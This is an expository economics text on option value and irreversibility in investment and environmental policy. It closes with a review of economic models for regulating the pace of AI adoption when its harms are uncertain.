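In *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995) checked whether Canadian copper companies had behaved as the theory predicts. They collected 60 major investments by 38 firms, counting new mines and expansions of more than 20 percent as major. For each investment, they also included up to six earlier years in which the firm could have invested but had not, for a total of 355 observations from 1955 to 1980.

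In their model, a firm invests when the price of copper reaches $k/(k-1)$ times its average total cost. They calculated this multiple for each year from interest rates and copper prices up to then. Volatility averaged 13.7 percent. The multiple averaged between about 1.4 and 2, depending on how they treated risk.

They then estimated how closely the prices at which firms actually invested followed the multiple. If firms used the ordinary net-present-value rule, the multiple should make no difference and its coefficient should be 0. If they followed option theory, the coefficient should be 1, meaning that a multiple 10 percent higher should go with a trigger price 10 percent higher.

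Harchaoui and Lasserre tried three versions of the model and could reject a coefficient of 0 in all three. They could not reject a coefficient of 1 in two versions. The third, which valued the option from the prices of traded assets, as in the calculation with borrowed widgets, failed that test. They call this failure inconclusive because the test relied on a further assumption that their data contradicted. In the published article of the same title (Harchaoui and Lasserre 2001), they value the option from asset prices and report that the model satisfactorily explains both the size and the timing of investments.

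This is good evidence against the idea that mining firms invest as soon as a project covers its costs, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The multiple depends on the copper market and interest rates, so it is the same for every firm in a given year, and the 60 investments are not 60 separate tests of it. The sample also leaves out deposits that nobody ever developed. A 10 percent rise in volatility, say from 20 to 22 percent, raised the trigger price by only about 2 percent.

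The model also leaves out the years it takes to build a mine. Pindyck describes a model he developed with Saman Majd in which slower construction raises the threshold, partly because the project's value at completion is more uncertain. But in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, a study of when American copper mines opened, Marmer and Slade (2018) point out that greater uncertainty can encourage investment in large, slow projects. A firm that waits for high prices before it starts digging may miss them.

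### Investments that can be partly undone

McDonald and Siegel remark that waiting would have no value if a company could always recover its costs. Most companies can recover some of them. Suppose the widget company can sell its factory next year, before it makes that year's widget, at a price it knows in advance. If the widget price falls, the factory will be worth 550, and the company will sell if the sale price is higher than that.

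| Resale price next year | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 550 or less | 300 | 386 |
| 700 | 368 | 386 |
| 740 | 386 | 386 |
| 800 | 414 | 386 |

The company should build immediately if it can resell the factory for more than 740. It could still lose up to 60 after bad news, but avoiding the cost of delay is worth that risk. Building now can therefore be better than waiting even when the investment is only partly reversible.

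Resale also lowers the ratio of expected earnings to cost that justifies building immediately. Without it, Pindyck's company should build immediately only if the factory costs less than 642, so the 1,100 it expects to earn must be at least 1.71 times the cost. With a guaranteed resale price of 700, it should build immediately at any cost up to 767, and the required ratio falls to 1.43.

Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, examine investments ranging from completely irreversible to completely reversible. When an investment is completely reversible, a company should invest if the project's net cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the money tied up in it. The widget company would compare 100 in sales with 73 in interest and ignore next year's price. Fisher and colleagues had found the same short-sighted rule to be correct for a reversible dam.

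The guaranteed resale price is the unrealistic part of the example. Pindyck points out that a steel plant is useful only for making steel. If demand for steel falls, the plant's owner will want to sell, but other steel companies will have heard the same news and won't pay much. Cars, office equipment and computers have buyers in many industries, but even these sell for much less than they cost new. Reversing decisions about staff is also expensive, because companies have to pay for hiring, training and dismissal. An analyst judging how reversible a project is should therefore ask what the company could recover after bad news, rather than in normal conditions.

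A company may also have to pay to leave a market. A mine owner has to restore the land, and even a temporary closure is expensive because an idle mine can flood or cave in. Pindyck describes a model by Dixit in which firms pay one fixed cost to enter a market and another to leave it. If prices were certain, a firm would enter when the price covered its running costs plus interest on the entry cost. It would leave when its yearly losses exceeded the interest on the exit cost. Under uncertainty, it waits for a higher price before entering. Once in, it tolerates a lower price before leaving, because the price may recover and it would then have to pay to come back.

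Economists call the result hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. Firms opened many copper mines in the 1970s, when prices were high, and kept them running in the mid-1980s, when real prices were the lowest since the Great Depression. Their continued production drove the price down further. The owners could have left at any time, and staying may have been sensible for each of them. People who are free to leave can therefore stay for years after their original reason for entering has disappeared.

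### Two option values

Environmental and investment economists had each found that irreversibility and learning make it worth waiting. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that both groups had found the same quantity. The working paper became an article in 2000.

In the notation of the two-period land model, $\hat V(0)$ is the value of preserving with learning and $V^*(0)$ is its value without learning. Developing now has the same value in both cases, $V(1)$. Let $V^n(0)$ be the value of never developing. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is then

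$$\text{DPOV}=\max\{V(1),\hat V(0)\}-\max\{V(1),V^n(0)\}.$$

Fisher replaced $V^n(0)$ with $V^*(0)$, so his planner could still develop later even without learning. He then subtracted as if preserving were the better choice in both brackets, so the first-period benefits cancel, leaving $\hat V(0)-V^*(0)$, the quasi-option value. But a planner without learning may prefer to develop immediately, in which case the second bracket equals $V(1)$ and the terms no longer cancel.

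Mensink and Requate (2003) pointed out the error in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", $V^*(0)-V(1)$, which is what the planner would gain or lose by waiting if she learned nothing. In the land example where developing earned 12 extra today, the pure postponement value is −12. The quasi-option value is 20, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 20 − 12 = 8.

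Their formula does not cover every case either. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, note that it assumes a planner who would develop immediately if she expected to learn nothing. If she would preserve even then, the two option values are equal when the right to develop later is worth nothing to her without new information.

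Traeger gives a relation that holds in all these cases. It adds the simple option value, SOV, to the quasi-option value. Written compactly,

$$\text{DPOV}=\max\{0,\ \text{QOV}+\text{SOV}-\max\{0,\text{NPV}\}\},$$

where NPV is the expected net present value.

In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal chances. If the planner goes ahead now, she can expect 2 for an outlay of 1, so the net present value is 1. If she postpones, she discounts both the cost and the payoff by a factor $\beta$ below 1. Without learning, postponing is worth $\beta$, the simple option value. With learning, she invests only if the payoff will be 4, so she has an even chance of gaining 3, which is worth $1.5\beta$ today. The quasi-option value is the difference between postponing with and without learning, $0.5\beta$. Postponing with learning is better than going ahead now only if $1.5\beta$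 is greater than 1, so the discount factor must exceed two-thirds.

| Discount factor | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Net present value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.35 | Postpone |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.05 | Postpone |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | Act now |

Acting now is better only if the discount factor is below two-thirds. If the information arrives within a year, that would require an interest rate above 50 percent, so the planner should almost certainly wait. If it takes ten years, any rate above about 4.1 percent makes acting now the better choice.

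If the good payoff is 2 instead of 4, the net present value and the simple option value are both 0. The quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are both $0.5\beta$. The equivalence Fisher claimed does hold in this case, because learning is the only reason to postpone.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) describes the Dixit–Pindyck value as the net value of preserving if the planner will learn. This value is easier to use in decisions than the quasi-option value. The planner should postpone if it is positive and follow the ordinary net-present-value rule if it is zero. A positive quasi-option value does not always mean she should postpone. At a discount factor of 0.5, it is still 0.25, although she should act now.

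## When the prospect of learning does not favour the reversible choice

In the examples so far, the prospect of learning never gave a planner or a company a reason to act at once, though other considerations sometimes did. This result depends on the all-or-nothing choice in the 1974 model, where later news is worthless to a planner who has already developed. If she can develop any amount, and benefits are nonlinear, she will usually have some land left to decide about. News is then worth something to her whatever she does today, and it may be worth more if she develops slightly more now.

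### When the planner chooses an amount

Let $x$ be the area she leaves wild now, and let $I(x)$ be the value that the prospect of learning adds to that choice. As before, $I(x)$ is never negative, but she is now comparing many values of $x$, so she needs to know whether $I(x)$ rises or falls as $x$ increases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* states that the irreversibility effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility.

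To see why, suppose $x^*$ is her best choice without learning and $\hat x$ is her best choice with it. Then $\hat x$ does at least as well as $x^*$ with learning and no better without it, so learning must add at least as much at $\hat x$ as at $x^*$. If $I(x)$ always rises with $x$, then $\hat x$ cannot be the smaller area.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reproduces a 1984 example by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont in which $I(x)$ falls. The example is abstract, but one can read it as a choice about the size of a nature reserve, which the planner can later shrink but not enlarge. There are two equally likely futures. In one, every unit of area is worth 2. In the other, a reserve of about 3 or about 9 units works well, but one of about 6 is useless. Protecting land costs nothing today up to 7.9 units, and each further unit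 costs 1.25.

A planner who will learn which future she faces should protect 7.9 units. She can shrink the reserve to 3 if the second future arrives, so extra land is useful to her only in the first. That land is worth 1 on average, which is less than it costs. A planner who will learn nothing has to keep the same reserve in both futures, and she should pay for more land, up to 8.9 units, to get closer to the larger good size. The prospect of learning therefore leads to a smaller reserve.

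### Epstein's condition

Larry Epstein published a more general test in 1980. Let $\pi$ be the list of probabilities that the planner assigns to the possible futures after she has heard the news, and let $J(x,\pi)$ be the best expected later benefit she can obtain if she chose $x$ earlier and now believes $\pi$. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of $J$, meaning how much a little more $x$ would add to later benefits:

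$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\ \text{concave in }\pi\ \Rightarrow\ \hat x\le x^*,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\ \text{convex in }\pi\ \Rightarrow\ \hat x\ge x^*.$$

The graph of a concave function never falls below the straight line joining any two of its points, and the graph of a convex function never rises above it. Better information never raises the best $x$ if the marginal value of today's choice is concave in later beliefs, and never lowers it if that marginal value is convex.

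This is again Jensen's inequality, but applied to the slope of the value instead of its level. Better information spreads out the beliefs the planner may end up with, while their average stays the same. If the slope is convex in those beliefs, the spread raises its average and makes a little more $x$ today more attractive. The condition determines which way learning moves the choice, but it does not involve irreversibility, so the analyst still has to work out which direction is the flexible one.

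Epstein's own savings problem can go either way. A saver has 100 to spend over three periods. Money she saves in the first period keeps its value until the second. Money she saves in the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chances. Saving is the flexible choice, because she can spend savings later but cannot get back what she has spent. Her utility from consuming $c$ in any period is

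$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\log c$ when $\gamma=1$. The number $\gamma$ is her relative risk aversion, and economists use this function more than any other. Here are her best first-period savings if she learns the return before the second-period decision, and if she does not.

| $\gamma$ | Savings without learning | Savings with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
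| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

The slope of her later value, if she has saved $s$, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}=s^{-\gamma}\big(1+m^{1/\gamma}\big)^{\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the expected value of $z^{1-\gamma}$ and $z$ is the return, 4 or ¼. Since $m$ is an average, it changes in a straight line with her beliefs. The expression is convex in $m$ when $\gamma$ is below 1 and concave when it is above 1.

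With $\gamma=0.5$, the saver does not much mind when she consumes, so she holds money back in case the return turns out to be high. With $\gamma=2$, she wants similar consumption in every period. Knowing the return will make her better off later by letting her divide her money better between the last two periods, so she spends more now to even out her consumption. She therefore commits more to the irreversible option because she expects to learn.

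### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

This matters in practice for climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so society may want to emit less today in case the damage proves serious. But a power company that buys equipment to reduce its emissions cannot get most of the money back, so society may instead want to invest less in pollution control today in case the equipment proves useless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed these two considerations against each other.

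Suppose a government can require filters now or in ten years, at a cost of 50 either way. The figures are invented present values. The pollutant is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the government will learn which in ten years. If it is harmful, emissions after that date would do 100 of damage, which filters would prevent, and emissions in the first ten years would do further, irreversible damage. If it is harmless, owners can sell their filters for whatever price they can get.

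| Lasting damage from ten years' delay, if harmful | Resale value of filters | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| 80 | 0 | 50 | 65 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 35 |

The government should act now if

$$p\times\text{lasting damage}>(1-p)\times\text{unrecoverable cost},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the pollutant is harmful. Each side is the average regret from one kind of mistake. In the first row, a government that expected to learn nothing would require filters at once, because waiting would cost it 60 on average. Only the prospect of learning leads it to wait and let the pollutant build up.

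*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) describes an early version of Kolstad's model, with three periods and a pollutant that never decays. Society can cut emissions in the first period or the second, and in between it learns something about the benefits. If abatement involves no sunk cost, faster learning means lower emissions at the start, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning could either raise or lower initial emissions. Kolstad's 1996 paper reaches the same general result with two periods.

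Pindyck's own model runs in continuous time. The stock of pollutant $M$ grows with emissions $E$ and decays at the rate $h$, so that $dM/dt=bE-hM$. Each year it does damage of $\theta M$, and $\theta$ follows the geometric Brownian motion that McDonald and Siegel assumed for the value of a project. The government can end emissions once and for all, at a sunk cost of $c$ per unit. It should do so when $\theta$ reaches

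$$\theta^*=\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{c\,(r-g)(r+h-g)}{b},$$

where $g$ is the average growth rate of $\theta$ and $k$ comes from the investment formula, with $g$ in place of $r-\delta$. The second fraction is the ordinary cost-benefit threshold. With 4 percent interest, no expected growth and 20 percent volatility, $k$ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage avoided is worth twice the cost of the policy.

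More uncertainty about future damage therefore means a later cut in emissions, even when the pollutant hardly decays. Slow decay lowers the ordinary threshold, but $h$ does not appear in $k$, so slow decay does not reduce the extra margin that uncertainty requires. One reason is that damage is proportional to the stock in this version. A tonne already in the air does not make the next tonne more harmful, and the government can still stop the next tonne at the same cost.

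In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr instead made the stock of pollutant itself uncertain and let damage rise more than proportionally with the stock. The government again decides when to pay a sunk cost for a single, permanent cut. If uncertainty is small, a slight increase in it brings the cut forward when abatement is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, but can otherwise delay it. If uncertainty is large enough, the government should usually cut immediately, because fluctuations raise average damage while the cost of abatement stays the same. For example, if damage is the square of the stock, a steady stock of 10 does damage of 100, but a stock that is equally likely to be 5 or 15 does 125 on average.

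Pindyck's results are consistent with Saphores and Carr's, because the uncertainty in one model is about how much harm a given stock does and in the other about how large the stock will be. But a government that knows only that "the climate is uncertain" cannot tell which model applies.

Learning can favour pollution even without sunk equipment. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, disagreed with economists who had inferred from the irreversibility effect that emissions should be lower if better information is coming. Their theoretical model has two periods and no sunk investment in abatement, so its only irreversibility is the build-up of gas. They found that the effect could still fail, and derived a sufficient condition for it to hold. They then added uncertainty and learning to economist David Maddison's empirical model of global warming. For most parameter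 values, the best level of abatement today was lower with learning than without.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) suggest in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* why the build-up of greenhouse gas may matter less than one would expect. A society that emits too much this decade can make up for it by emitting less in the next. The irreversibility constrains it only if it would want to emit less than zero, which Gollier and colleagues thought unlikely.

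The Ulphs' published finding compares a society that will learn with one that won't, and even the society that will learn may have good reason to cut its emissions substantially. The finding is narrower than what Times Higher Education reported, which was a controversial claim that cutting emissions would be economically damaging.

### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues wanted to know when the prospect of better science justifies more caution now, which is how they interpret the precautionary principle. In their model, people consume a product in two periods, and it may prove toxic. The harm depends on total exposure, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. Society solves

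$$\max_{c_1}\;u(c_1)+E\Big[\max_{c_2}E\big[v\big(c_2-X(ac_1+c_2)\big)\,\big|\,\text{news}\big]\Big],$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are consumption in the two periods, $a$ is the share of early consumption that remains toxic, and $X$ is the unknown harm per unit of exposure.

Their condition uses two properties of the later utility function $v$:

$$A=-\frac{v''}{v'},\qquad P=-\frac{v'''}{v''}.$$

$A$ is absolute risk aversion. $P$ is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly someone saves in response to a riskier future. A person can dislike risk without being prudent, if she would not put any money aside because of it. Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces early consumption only if

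$$P\ge 2A.$$

Good information has two opposing effects on how much people consume today. It lets them choose their later consumption better, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. The size of this effect depends on $A$. But acting on the information also exposes them to more extreme outcomes, since they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad. A prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today, and the size of this effect depends on $P$.

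For the standard utility function, $A=\gamma/c$ and $P=(\gamma+1)/c$. The condition becomes $\gamma+1\ge2\gamma$, which holds only if relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of $\gamma$ range from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the historical returns on shares. If the estimates above 1 are right, better information should increase early consumption in this model.

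The condition is enough for the standard utility function and its close relatives, for small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes. For any other utility function, better information calls for more caution in some circumstances and less in others.

So far the model has no irreversibility, because people can compensate for early exposure by consuming a negative amount later. Gollier and colleagues then ruled out negative consumption and computed an example in which news arrives as one of two messages. They varied the quality of the news from useless to correct 70% of the time.

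| $\gamma$ | Early consumption as news improves, without irreversibility | With irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | Does not change | Falls once the news is good enough |
| 2 | Rises | Falls slightly at some qualities of news and rises at others |

Irreversibility itself favours caution here, but the other effects can outweigh it when $\gamma$ is 2. The middle row may also explain why William Nordhaus and other climate modellers found that learning made little difference to policy. Many of their models used logarithmic utility ($\gamma=1$) and had no irreversibility constraint. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that, because of effects like these, the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis".

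### The defence of the irreversibility effect

Narain and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the original theory, replied that the exceptions are rarer than this literature implies. They regard Freixas and Laffont's example as a curiosity because it needs benefits with two separate peaks, whereas economists normally assume a single peak. When Narain and colleagues replaced the second peak with a steady rise, the irreversibility effect returned, so even a problem with two kinds of good outcome need not be an exception.

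Narain and colleagues also reinterpret an example from Epstein. A firm chooses its machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads it to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't. Epstein took the lack of a consistent direction as evidence against the effect. Narain and colleagues point out that the firm can neither add nor sell machines later, so it is not obvious whether a large or small stock is more flexible. They propose measuring flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. On that measure, a small stock is more flexible when workers can easily replace machines and a large stock is more flexible when they can't, so the prospect of learning moves the firm towards flexibility in both cases.

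This is a reasonable way to think about a factory, but it makes the effect harder to use, because someone has to work out which choice is flexible before using the theory to recommend one. A different measure of flexibility, such as how cheaply the firm can change its output, might give another answer.

Narain and colleagues also argue that the conditions of Epstein and of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary. If the slope of $J$ is neither concave nor convex, the effect may still hold for the particular news a planner expects. With the standard utility function and $\gamma$ above 1, however, Gollier and colleagues show that the slope is convex, so by Epstein's theorem, better information raises consumption, at least until the irreversibility constraint binds.

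Narain and colleagues accept one exception, the savings problem, as a real economic case, but they dispute its cause. In the standard utility function, $\gamma$ represents both how much a person dislikes risk and how unwilling she is to shift consumption between periods. They simulated savers with preferences that separate the two. Learning sometimes reduced savings when savers were unwilling to shift consumption, but never when they were willing, however much they disliked risk. This supports Kolstad's view that the irreversibility effect does not depend on risk aversion, although the evidence comes from simulations and not from a proof.

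This exception disappears if a project's benefits simply add up over the years, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It remains for a society that cares strongly about evenness between generations, and many people think climate policy should reflect that concern.

### A laboratory test

In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested on students whether people behave as Henry predicted. The students first made a choice that resembled choosing a portfolio and later one that resembled an investment. Rauchs and Willinger varied how much information the students could expect before the later choice and observed how much flexibility they kept. Students who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as predicted.

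In a companion paper, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) add that people who do not maximise expected utility could also behave this way. The subjects may have followed a simple rule of keeping their options open when they expected new information. That rule works well in Henry's problem, but it would mislead the saver with $\gamma=2$ or the government in the first row of the filter example if either assumed that the most cautious-looking choice was the one that kept options open.

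### When delay is irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's planner could always develop next year. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied the opposite problem, in which doing nothing is irreversible, and called it a sin of omission.

Their example is a lake that receives sewage. Nutrients in the sewage feed algae, which sink to the bottom and release the nutrients again, so the water stays green for some time after the sewage stops. Trout may take much longer to recover, or never recover if another fish has taken their place. An authority that delays treatment to learn more about the lake may learn it too late for treatment to help.

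Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if the authority expects that, unless it controls pollution then, control will never be worthwhile later, whatever it learns. In a critical period, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for controlling pollution. Its effect is less clear one period earlier, because the authority can still use new information before the damage becomes irreversible, and that information may be worth more if it has not yet acted. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that information is usually worth more to an authority that has controlled pollution, but they leave the question to case studies.

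Extinction is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a period critical. If the trout die out but nobody much values them, the authority may still find treatment worthwhile later. Conversely, a steel mill beside the lake could in principle become a bowling alley, but if the conversion would never be worth its cost, permission to build the mill is irreversible in practice.

Let $Q_{\text{act}}$ be what the prospect of learning adds to the value of acting now, and $Q_{\text{delay}}$ what it adds to the value of delay. Learning shifts the balance towards acting by

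$$Q_{\text{act}}-Q_{\text{delay}}.$$

Neither quantity can be negative. In the 1974 model, the $Q$ for developing is zero, so learning can only favour preservation. When both options leave something to decide, or both close something off, learning can favour either one, depending on which closes off the more valuable futures.

In the filter example with lasting damage of 20, news is worth 25 to a government that has waited, because it can avoid buying filters for a harmless pollutant. It is worth nothing to a government that has bought filters it cannot sell, and 20 to one that can resell them for 40. In either case, learning strengthens the case for delay. But if filters could no longer prevent any of the damage after ten years, news would be worth nothing to the government that had waited and still 20 to the one that could resell its filters.

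## When only acting produces the knowledge

The government deciding whether to install filters now or later will find out whether the pollutant is harmful either way. But a planner cannot learn whether there is oil under a stretch of wild land by leaving it alone. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusions change in this case. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made the same point independently. Fisher and Hanemann rejected Freeman's criticism about the sign of quasi-option value, but they agreed that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn about a development only by undertaking it.

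### A test well

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of oil under a tract of wild land. The figures here are invented present values in millions. Developing the whole tract will bring in 100 if there is oil and lose 60 if there isn't, because the landscape will be destroyed without yielding any oil. Preserving the land is worth 0. Development loses 12 on average, so a planner who can learn nothing more should preserve the land.

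A test costing 10 would settle the question. If she finds oil, she develops the tract. If she doesn't, she leaves the rest alone and loses only the part the test ruined. A test that ruins 5 percent of the land is worth 30 − 2.1 − 10 = 17.9, so she should run it.

In the notation used for the lake and the filters, $Q_{\text{delay}}$ is zero here, because waiting brings no news. If the test permanently ruins a share $c$ of the tract,

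$$Q_{\text{act}}=30\,(1-c).$$

The 30 is her expected gain from developing only when there is oil, and the factor $1-c$ appears because she can use the news only on the land the test leaves undeveloped. At $c=1$ the test develops the whole tract and the news is worthless, as it was to Arrow and Fisher's planner after she had developed. If she could restore the site, she could use the news on the whole tract, and $Q_{\text{act}}$ would be 30 however large the test.

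| Share of the tract the test disturbs | Value of testing if the damage is permanent | Value of testing if she can restore the site at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 17.9 | 20 |
| 30 percent | 7.4 | 20 |
| 50 percent | −1 | 20 |
| 100 percent | −22 | 20 |

If the damage is permanent, she should preserve the land once the test has to disturb more than about 48 percent of it. Fisher and Hanemann therefore thought the practical importance of Freeman's point depended on how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any development reveals everything, which favours a very small test. If developing each further acre reveals a little more, the best test may be medium-sized.

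Fisher and Hanemann also questioned whether the information comes only from developing. They granted that it does for oil off California, where companies have to drill exploratory wells. But in most cases where economists had applied quasi-option value, the main unknown was the environmental harm or the value of what would be lost, which researchers can study without development. Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the original result.

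For wild land, then, the objection is correct but applies narrowly. It applies more broadly to a new technology, because nobody can observe what people will do with a product until some of them have it.

### Learning about AI by waiting

Economists who model the adoption of AI give different advice, in large part because they make different assumptions about how society will discover its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024) assumes that the knowledge comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses in every sector that has adopted it. Some of those sectors will then be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that secondary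 schools might not be able to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

If a disaster is coming, its date is random and does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each quiet year therefore makes a disaster less likely. In the version they work through numerically, a sector should switch when

$$Q_N-Q_O>p\,\lambda\,\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{(H-1)\,Q_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

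The left side is the yearly gain from switching, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the sector's output under the new and old technologies. On the right side, $p$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The term in brackets is the present value of what a sector that could not switch back would lose, which is the old technology's output plus the new technology's damage in excess of its own output. $H$ is the damage as a multiple of output, $r$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates.

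Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, arriving after 20 years on average. Damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. The new technology starts out as productive as the old one, which improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, adoption should start slowly, then accelerate, and be complete after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent, complete adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for the better technology because the damage grows with its capabilities. Also, when growth is close to the discount rate, most of the benefits lie so far ahead that a short delay loses little by comparison.

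These long waits depend on $\eta$. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old. If one sector in ten could not switch back, instead of one in two, the waits given by the formula would fall from 40-odd years to about 22, and from almost 60 to about 34.

Firms will move faster than this if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. Regulators often use sandboxes to run trials, but in this model nobody learns from the adoption a sandbox allows. Acemoglu and Lensman say they separated learning from adoption mostly for simplicity, though they think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They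 acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, and leave experiments to later work.

### Learning about AI by using it

Gans (2024 manuscript, published 2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society can learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. A planner chooses how far society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ per period. AI is harmful with probability $\mu$, in which case full adoption also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. If AI is harmful and the planner adopts a share $x$ in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm is also $x$, so full adoption is certain to reveal it.

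If she would adopt fully after a first period in which no harm appeared, her expected total is

$$(x+\beta)(b-\mu d)+\beta\mu(d-b)\,x$$

when she can withdraw AI, and

$$(x+\beta)(b-\mu d)+\beta\mu(d-b)\,x(1-x)$$

when she cannot, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. The last term in each is the value of learning. With probability $\mu x$ she discovers a harm and avoids a net loss of $d-b$. If she can withdraw AI, she avoids the loss everywhere. If she can't, she avoids it only in the share $1-x$ that has not yet adopted, just as the planner with the test well can spare only the land she has left.

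Suppose the benefit is 10 and the damage is 30, with no discounting. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period. In the last column, we learn nothing from adoption, but a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting any harm before the second period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by acting, reversible | Learning by acting, irreversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
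|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 30 percent | Full | Full | 58 percent | None |
| 35 percent | None | Full | 46 percent | None |
| 45 percent | None | Full | None | None |
| 60 percent | None | None | None | None |

At 35 percent, a planner who will learn nothing should stay out, because she expects to lose 0.5 a period. If adoption is reversible and the only way to learn, she should accept that loss once, for a 65 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second period. In general, she should adopt fully if

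$$\mu<\frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{d+\beta b},$$

which is one half in the example. Without learning, the limit is $b/d$, or one third. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from his own algebra.)

Gans concludes that learning by acting generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible. The 30 percent row is an exception, because the planner would have adopted fully without the prospect of learning, and irreversibility gives her a reason to keep part of the economy out until she knows more. She should still begin by adopting in more than half of it. If a laboratory can produce the knowledge instead, she should not adopt at all in the first period. When adoption is reversible, the laboratory does not change her first-period choice, just as the survey did not change the choice when the dam was reversible.

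This result applies to real regulators only to the extent that the assumed link between adoption and detection holds. When adoption is reversible, full adoption is attractive because only full adoption is certain to expose the harm. If a trial in a few hundred firms would expose it almost as reliably, the regulator should run the trial, and it would hardly matter whether those firms could go back.

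### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm deciding how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society. The firm learns both by scaling up and by spending time at a given scale. It can stop scaling up at any point but can never scale back down. It is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it bears less of the harm or because it captures more of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator, who cannot be sure what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants.

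The regulator may impose taxes, caps or both. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she ran the firm with only her own information. She then forbids the firm to go faster and charges it nothing for staying within the limit. As new evidence comes in, from use or with time, she decides how much to raise the limit.

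They first prove that no policy can guarantee society more than the speed limit does, whatever the firm knows and however keen on risk it is. The firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. She could then do no better than run it herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always delivers at least as much. A firm that goes as fast as the cap allows does what she would have done. If it goes more slowly, it must have seen something that makes caution worthwhile even to a firm keener on risk than society is, so society gains from that caution too.

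The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. Any other policy with the guarantee must impose the same cap and must not, on balance, penalise a firm for reaching it, but it might, for instance, charge a firm more for stopping early than for going on. The regulator would later want to remove that difference, because a firm with bad news would then be more willing to stop.

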